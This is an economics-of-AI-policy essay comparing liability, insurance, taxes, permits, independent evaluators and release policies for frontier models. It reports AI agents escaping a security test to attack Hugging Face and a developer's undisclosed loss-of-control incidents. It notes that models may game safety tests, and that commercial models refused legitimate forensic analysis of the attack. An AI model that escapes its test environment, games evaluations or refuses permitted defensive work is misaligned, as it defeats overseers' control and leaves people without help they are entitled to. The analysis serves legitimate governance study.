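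Suppose an AI agent working for a bank breaks into a hospital's computers. If the final SAFE AI Act requires no proof of carelessness, the hospital would have to prove that the agent did it, that the action was unintended, and that it caused the hospital's losses. It would not have to reconstruct the developer's safety decisions. The two sides would instead argue over whether the action was "unintended", since the bank may have told the agent to get the data by any means. The clause would probably not cover a criminal who deliberately uses a model for fraud.

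The sponsors are still inviting comments on the text. The announcement from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs (*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026) emphasises civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models, and the proposal would let states adopt stronger protections. Hashim and colleagues criticise the 18-month wait before most of the measures take effect. Even once they are in effect, liability alone would not make the developer in the release example run its test, because the clause does not give it any more money to lose.

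California is using older law to sue OpenAI. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed the suit on 16 November 2026 over an incident in July, when AI agents escaped from a security test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 700 agents took part over two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI had told the models to hack, but not to leave the test environment. KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, reports that Hugging Face stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI linked the attack to its own testing.

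California makes two claims, and neither requires it to put a price on the harm:

- **Unfair competition.** The state has to prove an unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practice. Bonta argues that OpenAI's promises about safety were deceptive. According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had disclosed only 27 to the public.
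- **Public nuisance.** The state has to prove interference with a right that a community or a substantial number of people share. Bonta points to the danger for critical infrastructure and the public, Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. An attack on one company is not an obvious example, so this claim may be harder to prove.

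Huo (2026) writes in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* that California calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out for a problem every major developer has identified. The company also says it has since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

The fines could be tiny or enormous, depending on how a court counts violations. California is seeking $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants. If each of 80 incidents counted once against both, the total would be $400,000. Offsetting the $5 billion that the developer in the release example saves by not testing would take two million violations, a total a court could reach only by counting something like every misled customer.

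California also wants OpenAI to surrender any profits from the alleged violations. In the release example, skipping the test saves $10 billion in delay costs. If a court took that money back more than half the time, the developer would be better off testing. A court order to change OpenAI's practices could have a larger effect than either payment, but it would be regulation rather than a price on risk.

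Europe has a similar gap. The European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive, and incidents with AI agents have renewed calls for such a law (Jahangir, 2026, *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*). One issue is who should be responsible for harm during testing, before a developer has sold anything.

### Making developers pay for near misses

Intruders accessed five customer datasets at Hugging Face, so ordinary damages would be small. The incident matters more as a warning of what similar agents could do. Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* starts from the fact that most of the expected harm from AI comes from disasters too large for anyone to compensate. Weil proposes making developers pay for that harm early, through punitive damages (payments beyond the victim's loss) when a smaller accident reveals that they took a catastrophic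 risk.

Suppose an untested model has a 20 percent chance of causing a near miss, and a tested model has a 10 percent chance. Of the 2 trillion dollars of harm in a disaster, the developer cannot pay 1.5 trillion. That unpaid part has an expected value of 30 billion dollars without the test and 15 billion with it. If a court charges 150 billion dollars for each near miss, the expected payments match these amounts:

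| Billions of dollars | Release now | Test first |
|---|---|---|
| Payments after a disaster | 10 | 5 |
| Punitive damages after a near miss | 30 | 15 |
| Cost of delay | 0 | 10 |
| **Total cost to the developer** | **40** | **30** |

The developer now faces the same totals as society, and it can afford the 150 billion dollars. These totals ignore the small harm from the near miss itself. A court could also change the developer's decision with a much lower figure, since anything over 50 billion dollars makes the test worthwhile.

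This works only if near misses are common enough. If an untested model caused one only 5 percent of the time, the full charge would be $600 billion, which is more than the developer owns.

A developer might also prevent near misses without making a catastrophe any less likely. Suppose a filter costs 1 billion dollars and lowers the chance of a near miss from 20 to 2 percent, but doesn't change the chance of a catastrophe. The developer's total cost with the filter is 14 billion dollars, less than half the cost of testing, so it buys the filter and skips the test. Society still faces the full risk of catastrophe and is much less likely to get a warning first.

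In the discussion of the online post *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil accepts this objection and proposes high damages only for accidents that become rarer when the catastrophic risk falls. If the filter can remove a type of near miss by itself, damages for that type should be low. This rule is sensible, but to apply it a court needs to know how each precaution affects the risk of a disaster that has never happened.

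Existing law is another obstacle to Weil's proposal. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court indicated that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation. If a near miss caused $1 billion of harm, the charge in the example would be 150 times the compensation. The proposal would probably need new legislation, which might itself face a constitutional challenge.

Large damages also give developers a strong reason to hide near misses. If only 27 in every 80 became public, as California alleges happened with OpenAI's incidents, the charge for each known case would have to rise from $150 billion to about $440 billion to have the same effect. A duty to report incidents, with a separate penalty for hiding them, would therefore be an important part of such a scheme.

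Legal scholars disagree about how much AI policy should depend on lawsuits. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung see tort law, the law of compensation for injuries, mainly as a way to fill gaps until regulators write rules. Weil (2024) answers in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that liability addresses the core problem directly. Weil's view is more convincing for accidents that are frequent and easy to trace. If no near misses precede a disaster, courts have no earlier case in which to award damages, so a regulator has to act first.

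### Insurance

According to Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026), Weil would also require developers to carry insurance, with the minimum coverage rising as models gain potentially dangerous capabilities. Developers are unlikely to buy enough voluntarily, because coverage beyond their own assets mostly protects other people.

Suppose the insurer pays claims up to a limit, the developer owes nothing further, and the premium equals the expected payout:

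| Required cover | Premium without the test | Premium with the test | Saving from testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 billion dollars | 10 billion | 5 billion | 5 billion |
| 1 trillion | 20 billion | 10 billion | 10 billion |
| 1.5 trillion | 30 billion | 15 billion | 15 billion |
| 2 trillion | 40 billion | 20 billion | 20 billion |

The test costs 10 billion dollars, so the developer runs it if the required insurance cover is above 1 trillion. If the developer's own 500 billion dollars also remained at stake, 500 billion of insurance would be enough to reach that threshold.

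The premium has to depend on the test. If an insurer cannot tell whether a developer tested and charges everyone 30 billion dollars for full cover, the test saves the developer nothing. Insurance has then made the incentive worse, because an uninsured developer would at least have saved 5 billion dollars in expected liability. In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Weil argues that insurers would assess the risk honestly because their own capital depends on it. (Who should measure the risk is a problem of market design, which the next section takes up.)

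Insurers, however, are pulling back from covering AI. In *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, published by the think tank CSIS, Allen (2026) warns that businesses may hesitate to use AI if they cannot insure it, and proposes four policies to build up a market for AI insurance.

AI is hard to insure partly because it has little history of losses, and models change too quickly for old claims to be a good guide to new ones. Many losses could also happen at once. Suppose an insurer sells 10,000 policies, each with a 1 percent chance of a claim for 1 million dollars. If the claims are independent, the insurer expects to pay 100 million dollars and will almost never pay more than 130 million. But if all the customers rely on the same AI model, and the claims would all come from a single shared fault, the insurer has a 1 percent chance of having to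 pay 10 billion. The average cost is the same, but the insurer needs far more capital to cover that loss.

Catastrophe cover would be larger still. American property and casualty insurers have combined capital of roughly $1 trillion, about the level of cover at which the developer in the example starts testing. They also need that capital to cover fires, storms and car crashes. Insurance could not cover human extinction, because no insurer would be left to pay.

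Nuclear power had a similar problem. Private insurers would not cover the worst accidents, so Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957. Each American reactor site now carries about 500 million dollars of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the operators of all the reactors share the bill, up to a total of about 16 billion dollars. This gives operators a reason to care about each other's safety.

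But the law also limits their liability to that total. With the same limit in the release example, the test would reduce the developer's expected liability by only 160 million dollars, a small fraction of what the test would cost. A pool of AI developers would need a much higher limit, and only a few members would share the cost, compared with more than ninety reactors in the nuclear pool.

After the September 2001 attacks, insurers began excluding terrorism from their policies. The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002 requires insurers to offer the cover and has the government pay most of the losses above a threshold, up to a yearly limit of $100 billion for the whole programme. The government charges nothing in advance for this guarantee. This does limited damage to incentives because the owner of an office building has little influence on whether terrorists attack it. An AI developer has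 much more control over its own risk, so a free guarantee would encourage it to take more risk.

A government guarantee to compensate victims could still provide relief. *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, treats relief for victims as a separate approach from deterrence and market-based governance. A government could combine relief with deterrence by also charging developers a premium that reflects their testing.

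Setting such a premium requires estimating losses that have never occurred. In *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, Carpenter (2026) points out that the federal government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks. Carpenter wants the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. For example, the Treasury could describe an AI-assisted cyberattack on the payments system and ask each insurer what it would have to pay.

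This would be cheap and would show where insurers' estimates differ most. It would be better at estimating the cost of a disaster than its probability, though. In the release example, it could help establish the $2 trillion figure, but not whether testing halves the risk.

### Taxes and deposits

A tax can charge for the risk without waiting for an accident. Economists call a tax on an activity that harms others a Pigouvian tax, after the economist Arthur Pigou. If the government charged the developer for the full expected harm, the bill would be 40 billion dollars for an untested release and 20 billion for a tested one. Including the cost of delay, the developer would pay 40 billion to release now and 30 billion to test first, so it would test. Its limited assets would no longer matter, because it could easily pay 40 billion dollars in advance. (The sums assume that the tax replaces liability.)

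The tax doesn't have to be exactly right. If the government estimated the harm of a disaster at 1.2 trillion dollars instead of 2 trillion, the test would still save 12 billion dollars in tax, and the developer would run it. But the government does need a good estimate of how much the test lowers the risk. If it believed that the test lowered the risk only from 2 to 1.6 percent, testing would save 8 billion dollars in tax, and the developer would skip it.

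Correcting a wrong risk estimate from experience would take a very long time. Suppose developers release 50 models. The chance that none of them causes a disaster is 36 percent if the risk per release is 2 percent, and 61 percent if it is 1 percent. Fifty safe releases would therefore be weak evidence about which estimate was right.

Developers would also push for low risk estimates, as they would under a cap on risk. Lowering the estimate by a tenth of a percentage point would save a developer 2 billion dollars on a single release.

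A refundable deposit avoids the need to estimate each model's probability of causing a disaster. Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, suggest that a developer could pay a deposit and get it back with interest if its model causes no safety problems within a set period. They compare this to bottle deposits, which after one year in Michigan had led people to return 95 percent of bottles.

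With the near-miss probabilities used above and a deposit of 100 billion dollars, testing would lower the developer's expected losses by 10 billion, more than the 5 billion needed to change its decision. Unlike with punitive damages, the government would already hold the money when something went wrong. But developers would still be tempted to hide near misses, or to prevent them without reducing the larger danger. Few new companies could raise such a deposit, so the scheme would also protect the largest developers from competition.

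### Charges or permits

A tax sets the price of a risky activity, while permits set the amount. Weitzman (1974) worked out in *Prices vs. Quantities* which is better when the government doesn't know how much the activity is worth to companies.

Suppose a regulator wants to limit the number of chips used to train frontier models and believes the best number is 50,000. It expects the 50,000th chip to be worth $60,000 a year to developers and to do $60,000 of harm a year. The regulator can issue 50,000 permits or charge $60,000 a year per chip. If its beliefs are right, developers will use 50,000 chips either way.

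Now suppose that chips turn out to be worth 20,000 dollars more or less than expected, with equal probability, and that the value of the last chip falls by 1,000 dollars for every 1,000 chips in use. With permits, developers still use 50,000 chips. With the charge, they use 70,000 or 30,000. Which mistake costs more depends on how quickly the harm increases. (The figures are invented.)

| Extra harm from the last chip for every 1,000 chips added | Average loss with permits | Average loss with a charge |
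|---|---|---|
| 3,000 dollars | 50 million dollars | 450 million dollars |
| 333 dollars | 150 million | 17 million |

The loss is the difference in value from the outcome that a fully informed regulator would choose. Weitzman's general rule for straight-line costs and harms is:

advantage of a charge = σ² × (c − b) / (2c²)

- σ is the typical error in the regulator's estimate of what a chip is worth.
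- c is how fast the value of the last chip falls as developers use more.
- b is how fast the harm from the last chip rises.

A charge is better if c is larger than b, and permits are better if b is larger. Permits therefore suit a danger with a threshold, such as a scale of training above which a model might escape human control. A charge suits harms that build up gradually, such as electricity use or spam.

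Weitzman's full formula also accounts for cases where an activity's value and its harm rise together. If a discovery makes chips much more valuable to developers and also makes the resulting models more dangerous, a charge lets chip use grow just as it becomes more dangerous. This favours permits, which cap chip use.

In both cases, the regulator has to choose what to count. Permits for risk itself would work in the release example. If each permit allowed one percentage point of risk and cost 20 billion dollars, a developer would need two permits for an untested release and one for a tested release. But the government would have to measure the same risk that it would for a tax. A cap on the hazard rate has the same problem.

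Compute is much easier to count, but it is less closely linked to risk. If the developer in the example had to pay an extra 5 billion dollars for the compute used to train its model, its expected cost would rise from 10 to 15 billion without the test and from 15 to 20 billion with it, so it would still skip the test. A charge that also applied to compute used for testing would give it even more reason to do so.

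A fixed limit on compute also becomes less strict as software improves. If better software doubles what developers can do with each chip every year, the same limit allows eight times as much effective compute after three years. The regulator would have to cut the number of permits regularly, and every company that had paid for them would oppose the cuts.

### Compute prices and safety subsidies

Higher compute prices can change how carefully developers work, as well as how much they build. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models this with competing developers who divide their spending between safety, which lowers the chance of a disaster, and performance, which helps them beat their rivals.

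Jensen and colleagues find that when developers are alike, a higher price of compute makes the race safer only if performance grows faster with spending than safety does. Suppose a price rise halves the resources developers can buy for both performance and safety. If performance grows with the 0.8 power of resources and safety with the 0.4 power, performance falls by 43 percent and safety by only 24 percent. If the powers are swapped, safety falls more than performance, and expensive compute makes the race more dangerous. Which case applies to real AI depends on how much compute safety research needs, which nobody has measured reliably.

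Subsidies can also increase the risk of a disaster in the model. A large enough subsidy to one developer can make a disaster as unlikely as the government wants, and supporting a developer that takes safety much more seriously than its rivals usually reduces the risk. But supporting one that is only somewhat more safety-conscious often increases it. A government that gives cheap compute to the developer with the best reputation for safety could therefore make a disaster more likely by making the race closer.

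Paying for particular safety work is less risky than supporting a whole company. In the release example, a 6 billion dollar subsidy for the test would lower the developer's cost of testing from 15 to 9 billion, less than the 10 billion it expects to pay if it releases now. Taxpayers would spend 6 billion dollars to make society 10 billion better off. The government would need to know that the test is worth its cost, but not how likely a disaster is. It would also have to check that developers run a real test and don't collect the money for work they would have done anyway.

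### A carbon market for compute

Bornstein and Bedi make the most detailed recent proposal for tradable AI permits. Their cap-and-trade system would reward companies for using less computation when they run AI models. Companies would trade allowances, as power stations do in carbon markets, and efficient companies could sell the ones they did not need. They designed the system to reduce emissions and to help universities and small companies compete with the largest developers, not to prevent catastrophe.

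Some features of carbon markets would be unhelpful for that purpose. Bornstein and Bedi explain that existing markets usually hand out free allowances by benchmarking, which gives each company allowances in proportion to its output. Suppose the benchmark is 8 units of compute per thousand answers. A company that needs 6 can sell 2, and a company that needs 10 must buy 2. If both companies double the number of answers they produce, their allowances double too, so benchmarking rewards efficiency but does not limit total compute.

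Efficiency can also defeat a limit on dangerous capabilities. Bornstein and Bedi cite the Chinese developer DeepSeek as a success story because American restrictions on chip exports gave it a reason to build strong models with less compute. This is good for emissions, but it is also evidence that limiting compute to hold back dangerous models can push developers to find ways around the limit.

Their one argument about safety is that it is dangerous for a few companies to control the most advanced AI, and that wider access would spread that power. However, in most of the race models from the previous section, more competitors meant more risk, so bringing new companies to the frontier could make a catastrophe more likely even if it made power less concentrated. Helping small companies run existing models cheaply would add less to this risk than helping them train more capable ones.

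### When each instrument fails

The table shows the developer's expected costs in the release example, in billions of dollars. The tax, insurance and risk permits replace ordinary liability, while the other instruments apply in addition to it.

| Instrument | Release now | Test first | Fails when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | 10 | 15 | The harm is much larger than the developer's assets |
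| Negligence | 10 | 10 | Courts cannot tell which precautions were missing or whether they would have helped |
| Punitive damages of 150 billion for a near miss | 40 | 30 | Near misses are rare, developers hide them, or preventing them leaves the larger danger in place |
| Insurance for the full harm | 40 | 30 | Insurers cannot see the testing or do not have enough capital |
| Tax on expected harm | 40 | 30 | The government cannot tell how much testing lowers the risk |
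| Refundable deposit of 100 billion | 30 | 25 | Developers hide near misses or cannot raise the money |
| Risk permits at 20 billion per percentage point | 40 | 30 | The government cannot measure the risk |
| Charge or permits for compute, costing 5 billion | 15 | 20 | The danger depends on how developers use compute, or software improves quickly |
| Subsidy of 6 billion for the test | 10 | 9 | Developers collect it for worthless tests or for work they would have done anyway |

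## Designing markets for safety testing and for access to dangerous capabilities

Taxes, insurance premiums and penalties for near misses all require somebody to judge how dangerous a model is. An outside evaluator that the developer chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient.

Credit ratings are the standard warning about letting companies choose and pay their own evaluators. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that sold mortgage bonds chose and paid the agencies that rated them, and an agency that gave low grades could lose the business to a rival. Many bonds with top ratings later failed. Hadfield and Clark, in *Regulatory Markets* (2023), add that the law shielded the agencies from liability for their errors and that no government body formally oversaw them.

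### An evaluator's choice

Suppose an evaluator finds a serious fault in a developer's model. Future work for this developer is worth 40 million dollars to the evaluator. If it reports the fault, there is a 50 percent chance that the developer hires someone else next time. If it leaves the fault out, there is a 5 percent chance that the truth emerges and costs the evaluator everything it owns, 100 million dollars. (The figures are invented.)

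| Arrangement | Expected cost of a strict report | Expected cost of a lenient report | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer chooses the evaluator | 20 million | 5 million | Lenient |
| Same, with a fine of 500 million for hiding faults | 20 million | 5 million | Lenient |
| Same, but repeat tests raise the chance of exposure to 25 percent | 20 million | 25 million | Strict |
| Regulator assigns evaluators, so the chance of dismissal is 5 percent | 2 million | 5 million | Strict |

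The large fine changes nothing because the evaluator cannot pay it, just as a developer cannot pay for a $2 trillion disaster. Repeat tests and protection from dismissal both work.

In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested similar changes on pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there normally chose and paid their auditors, who often falsely reported emissions just below the legal limit. For about half of the factories in the experiment, auditors were instead assigned at random, paid from a central pool and subject to repeat measurements. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to pass a factory that broke the limit, and the factories cut their pollution. Because the changes were made together, the experiment cannot show which mattered most. Pollution is also much easier to remeasure than the risk from an AI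 model.

### Regulatory markets

Hadfield and Clark want evaluators to compete, but not on leniency. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which such a scheme would regulate. The two published an earlier version as *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020). Their proposal divides the work among three parties:

- The government sets an outcome, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and licenses private regulators whose methods achieve it.
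- Private regulators, which can be companies or nonprofits, develop the tests and rules and compete for customers on cost and efficiency.
- Developers must buy from a licensed regulator, but they can choose which one and switch.

A private regulator whose customers miss the target can lose its licence. Hadfield and Clark think governments are bad at inventing testing technology, and they hope that guaranteed demand will attract investors and engineers to the work.

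One example is red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. The government would require every frontier developer to have a contract with a licensed red-teaming company by a set date. A group of experts would license only companies whose tests give high confidence that terrorists could not use a model to make biological weapons. The experts would define "high confidence" and revise the definition as they learned more.

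The scheme suits outcomes that a government can count, such as car accidents. An AI-assisted biological attack may never happen, so the experts would in practice be licensing methods that they find convincing. Loss of control is an even harder case for the scheme. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody has a settled way to measure whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that a good test score may only mean a model has learned to game the test.

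The small number of frontier developers is another problem. Hadfield and Clark accept that two or three developers could not support a competitive market of regulators. They also argue that overseeing five or ten private regulators is easier than overseeing a thousand companies. But that advantage disappears if there are only about six companies. The government also still has to pay for good oversight. Hadfield and Clark cite the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, which followed repeated warnings that America's aviation regulator had too little money to supervise Boeing properly.

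### Paying for deterrence

*Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models how a government should pay private regulators. In the model, a careful regulator spends 1 unit more than a careless one and catches 60 percent of unsafe companies, while a careless one catches none. Companies can see how careful their regulator is before deciding whether to cut corners on safety.

The government has 1.2 units to spend per company and compares two payment rules. A bounty rewards a regulator only for catching an unsafe company. A "vigilant" payment goes to every regulator, but the government takes it back from any that missed unsafe behaviour. The table gives each regulator's profit:

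| How companies behave | Bounty: careful regulator | Bounty: careless regulator | Vigilant: careful regulator | Vigilant: careless regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only if the regulator is careful | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The last row matters most because it describes companies that respond to inspection. With a bounty, a careful regulator deters its customers from misbehaving and then has nobody to catch. It loses money and stops being careful, and the companies go back to cutting corners. A larger bounty would not help, because the careful regulator never collects it. The vigilant payment rewards deterrence, which makes being careful profitable.

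The model assumes that the government discovers everything a careless regulator missed, so the vigilant payment only has to exceed the extra cost of being careful. If the government discovers only half of the missed cases, the payment has to be more than twice that cost, and if it discovers a tenth, more than ten times. The government therefore needs skilled inspectors of its own to make private inspection work.

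The case against bounties depends on companies knowing how hard a regulator will look. This assumption is realistic for frontier developers, who arrange the evaluators' access and can see how many people are testing and for how long. Bounties would work better for surprise inspections.

Bova and colleagues also consider a government that inspects every company itself and is as good as private regulators at catching unsafe ones. Direct inspection stops more dangerous behaviour, but it also slows companies down when the risk is small enough to be worth taking. Private regulators do better overall in the model because they give up in those cases. However, needless delay is a minor concern when the harm to outsiders is large. For catastrophic risks, the argument for private regulators therefore depends on whether they find faults better than the government does.

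### Who pays, who can veto and who can dismiss

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR was receiving access similar to an employee's. Under the company's criteria for independence, evaluators should not hold its shares or depend on it financially or operationally. METR is a nonprofit that takes donations, which removes much of the worry about fees. But the six-member team does depend on Anthropic for equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

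Anthropic cannot veto the team's reports but can require some redactions, according to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026). *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was covered by older terms that did include a veto, but Anthropic redacted nothing. METR's later assessment of research at Anthropic was heavily redacted, probably because METR had greater access under the new terms. The earlier review relied only on Anthropic's own report, so there were fewer secrets to redact. METR could at least tell readers about the redactions in the later assessment and describe the important ones.

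METR has also disagreed with Anthropic in public. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Dismissal is the weakest point. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026), a blog post published a month before the new terms, argues that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. It also quotes METR's acknowledgement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. The arrangement is still voluntary. An evaluator funded by donations may not fear losing a fee, but it cannot do its work without access, so the threat of dismissal could still make it lenient.

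*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests rules that would weaken ties between evaluators and AI companies. Evaluators' staff might have to sell any shares in AI companies, people who recently worked for a developer could not sit on the board, and the law could cap the proportion of staff who come from the industry. Strict limits would make it harder to find qualified people, because much of the expertise is in those companies.

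OpenAI made agreements with four evaluators in November 2026: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but the company can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Using several evaluators makes it harder for a developer to hide a bad finding if their scopes overlap. If each examines a different subject, the developer can remove the only evaluator of a subject by ending one agreement.

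Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) describes two laws that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September, which begin to set rules for who may audit AI. One sets criteria for designating independent verification organisations. The other creates a register of AI auditors by 2029 and bars unregistered auditors from doing the audits it covers. Those audits assess the internal controls that a company needs to comply with state law. This is narrower than Hadfield and Clark's scheme, in which the government also sets the outcome.

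Some of the bills before Congress would prevent developers from dismissing their evaluators. Hashim and colleagues report that the draft SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies, and that Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. Developers could still lobby the politicians who set government inspectors' budgets. Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, under which evaluators would not need a licence, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). If developers could also choose their evaluators, they could look for a lenient one.

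### Standards without formal regulation

Roger Myerson, who shared a Nobel prize for work on mechanism design, suggests in *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that safety standards could rise even if governments do not regulate. He adds that the need for caution is greatest in the countries that adopt AI first.

Private standards have worked before. Hadfield and Clark describe how steamboat boilers kept exploding until the Franklin Institute, a private body, developed standards for building and maintaining them in 1836. The Monopoly Problem (2026), in *Antitrust and AI's Threat to Humanity*, notes that private bodies now set standards for products ranging from construction materials to electrical goods. Unlike courts, which usually act after someone has been hurt, such standards apply beforehand.

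The existing standards for AI are much vaguer than a boiler code. The main international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, requires a company to adopt an AI policy and assess the impacts of its AI systems, but leaves the technical details to the company. Hadfield and Clark also object that most of the experts who write such standards work for the companies that will use them. They think private engineers have no right to settle disputed questions such as what counts as discrimination. That objection is weaker for catastrophes, since nearly everyone agrees that AI systems should not kill people, as they agreed that boilers should not.

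Giving developers a reason to comply is harder. Steamboat passengers could refuse to board a dangerous boat, but a customer who buys an AI model gains little from safeguards that protect strangers. A voluntary standard against catastrophe therefore needs support from an insurer, a government that buys AI services, or someone else who can withhold something the developer values. The White House accord relies on the companies themselves. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, criticises it for letting them define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

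### Who should get a dangerous capability?

When testing finds a dangerous capability, somebody has to decide who may use it. Many such capabilities are dual-use, meaning they can do good or harm depending on the user. For example, a model that finds security holes can help people fix them or exploit them.

Governments have usually controlled dual-use technology by keeping it away from dangerous people. Siegmann gives three reasons why this is harder for AI than for uranium:

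- Many more organisations make AI, mostly companies seeking a profit.
- A thief can copy a model without the owner noticing.
- The threat is less clear, since it could come from governments, terrorists, criminals or careless users.

Siegmann also asks whether dual use is itself a market failure. Human workers are dual-use too, and few people think this is a flaw in the labour market. For AI, the market failure is the externality from harmful uses.

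A developer can withhold a model completely, offer tiered access, or release it openly. With tiered access, vetted users get fuller access than the public. The developer runs the model on its own servers, so it can monitor users and cut them off. With an open release, anyone can download the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. Users can then run the model privately and adapt it, but they can also remove its safeguards, and the developer can never recall it.

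### Whom withholding delays

Commey (2026) observes in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that withholding a model delays only people who cannot get a similar one elsewhere. A foreign spy agency may steal the model or build its own, while a small hospital's security team has to wait for the release.

In the main example, sophisticated adversaries take about 1.05 years on average to find a substitute, and ordinary defenders take 1.43 years. In each case the chance of finding one is constant over time. Opportunistic attackers, who have few skills and little money, find almost none. These assumptions determine how much an open release changes each group's chance of having the capability after a year:

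| Group | Chance of having it if the developer withholds the model | Increase from open release |
|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 61% | 39 percentage points |
| Defenders | 50% | 50 points |
| Opportunistic attackers | about 0% | about 100 points |

Withholding a dangerous capability gives sophisticated adversaries an advantage over defenders whenever the adversaries find substitutes faster. Withholding can still be the better policy because it keeps the capability from opportunists.

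Commey uses the July attack on Hugging Face to illustrate how safeguards can hinder defenders. Its staff wanted AI models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack. Commercial models refused, because their safeguards treated the real attack commands as offensive material. Hugging Face finished the analysis with GLM 5.2, an open model run on its own computers. One incident cannot show how often this happens, but it is a good reason to give identified emergency responders special access in advance.

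Another option is a defender-first window, in which selected defenders get the model before the public does. The window gives them a real head start only if they put protection in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. If μ is the rate at which defenders finish, λ is the rate at which adversaries find substitutes, and τ is the length of the window in years, the chance of a head start is:

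μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

In the main example, defenders need about five months on average (μ = 2.5) and λ is 0.95. A three-month window has a 42 percent chance of success, and a 1.7-year window has a 72 percent chance. If defenders need two years, as they might to develop a vaccine, even an endless window has only a 34 percent chance. A window therefore works better for software flaws that companies can patch quickly than for biological threats.

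### Which release policy does best?

Commey compares four policies by their total benefits minus harms, with future effects discounted. The last column comes from varying thirteen assumptions in 2,048 combinations:

| Policy | Welfare in the main example | Share of combinations in which it is best |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled access on the developer's servers | −1.46 | 18% |
| Defenders first, then open release with safeguards | −1.07 | 31% |
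| Immediate open release with safeguards | −1.11 | 44% |
| Immediate open release with minimal restrictions | −1.96 | 7% |

Safeguards help even though experts can remove them, because they deter casual misuse. The best window in the main example lasts 1.7 years, but Commey warns against treating this as a recommendation because it is close to the model's two-year maximum.

The percentages depend on which values Commey chose to test, so they are not probabilities that a policy is right. Testing wider ranges raises the share for controlled access from 18 to 32 percent. Controlled access performs best in 2.5 percent of the combinations in the lowest quarter of the range for opportunistic misuse and 38 percent in the highest quarter. The speed of sophisticated adversaries matters less. The share for controlled access falls from 25 percent when they are slowest to 13 percent when they are fastest.

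The good results for open release also depend on Commey's assumption that open models bring much larger benefits that have little to do with security, such as privacy, competition and local control. If these benefits were the same under every policy, welfare from immediate release with safeguards would fall to about −1.86, and controlled access would rank first. Controlled access would also rank first if the irreversible harm from open release were somewhat more than three times as large as Commey assumes. It is easy to imagine harm that large from a capability that could help cause a pandemic.

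The model's assumption that controlled access keeps opportunistic misuse low forever also favours withholding. But if a rival releases a similar open AI model, opportunists get the capability however careful the first developer was. Commey cites an estimate by the UK AI Security Institute that leading open models match the cyber capabilities of closed ones released four to seven months earlier. One developer's restraint may therefore delay opportunists' access to cyber capabilities by only months, unless others hold back too.

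Developers should not decide alone whether to release a model, because they can profit from the wrong choice. A company that sells access to its model earns more by keeping it closed, even when defenders need it. A company that wants to undercut a rival or make its own model the standard may release it even when that does others more harm than good. An independent reviewer would have to estimate how soon each group could find a substitute and how quickly defenders could use the model to protect people, and Commey finds that nobody has measured either.

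## Designing incentives for an AI system

Developers rely heavily on reinforcement learning to make models do what people want, since controlling who can use a model does not achieve this. A grader, usually an automated program, scores the model's attempts at a task, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. In principal-agent terms, the developer is the principal, the AI system is the agent, and the score, or reward, acts as the contract between them.

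### Contracts with gaps

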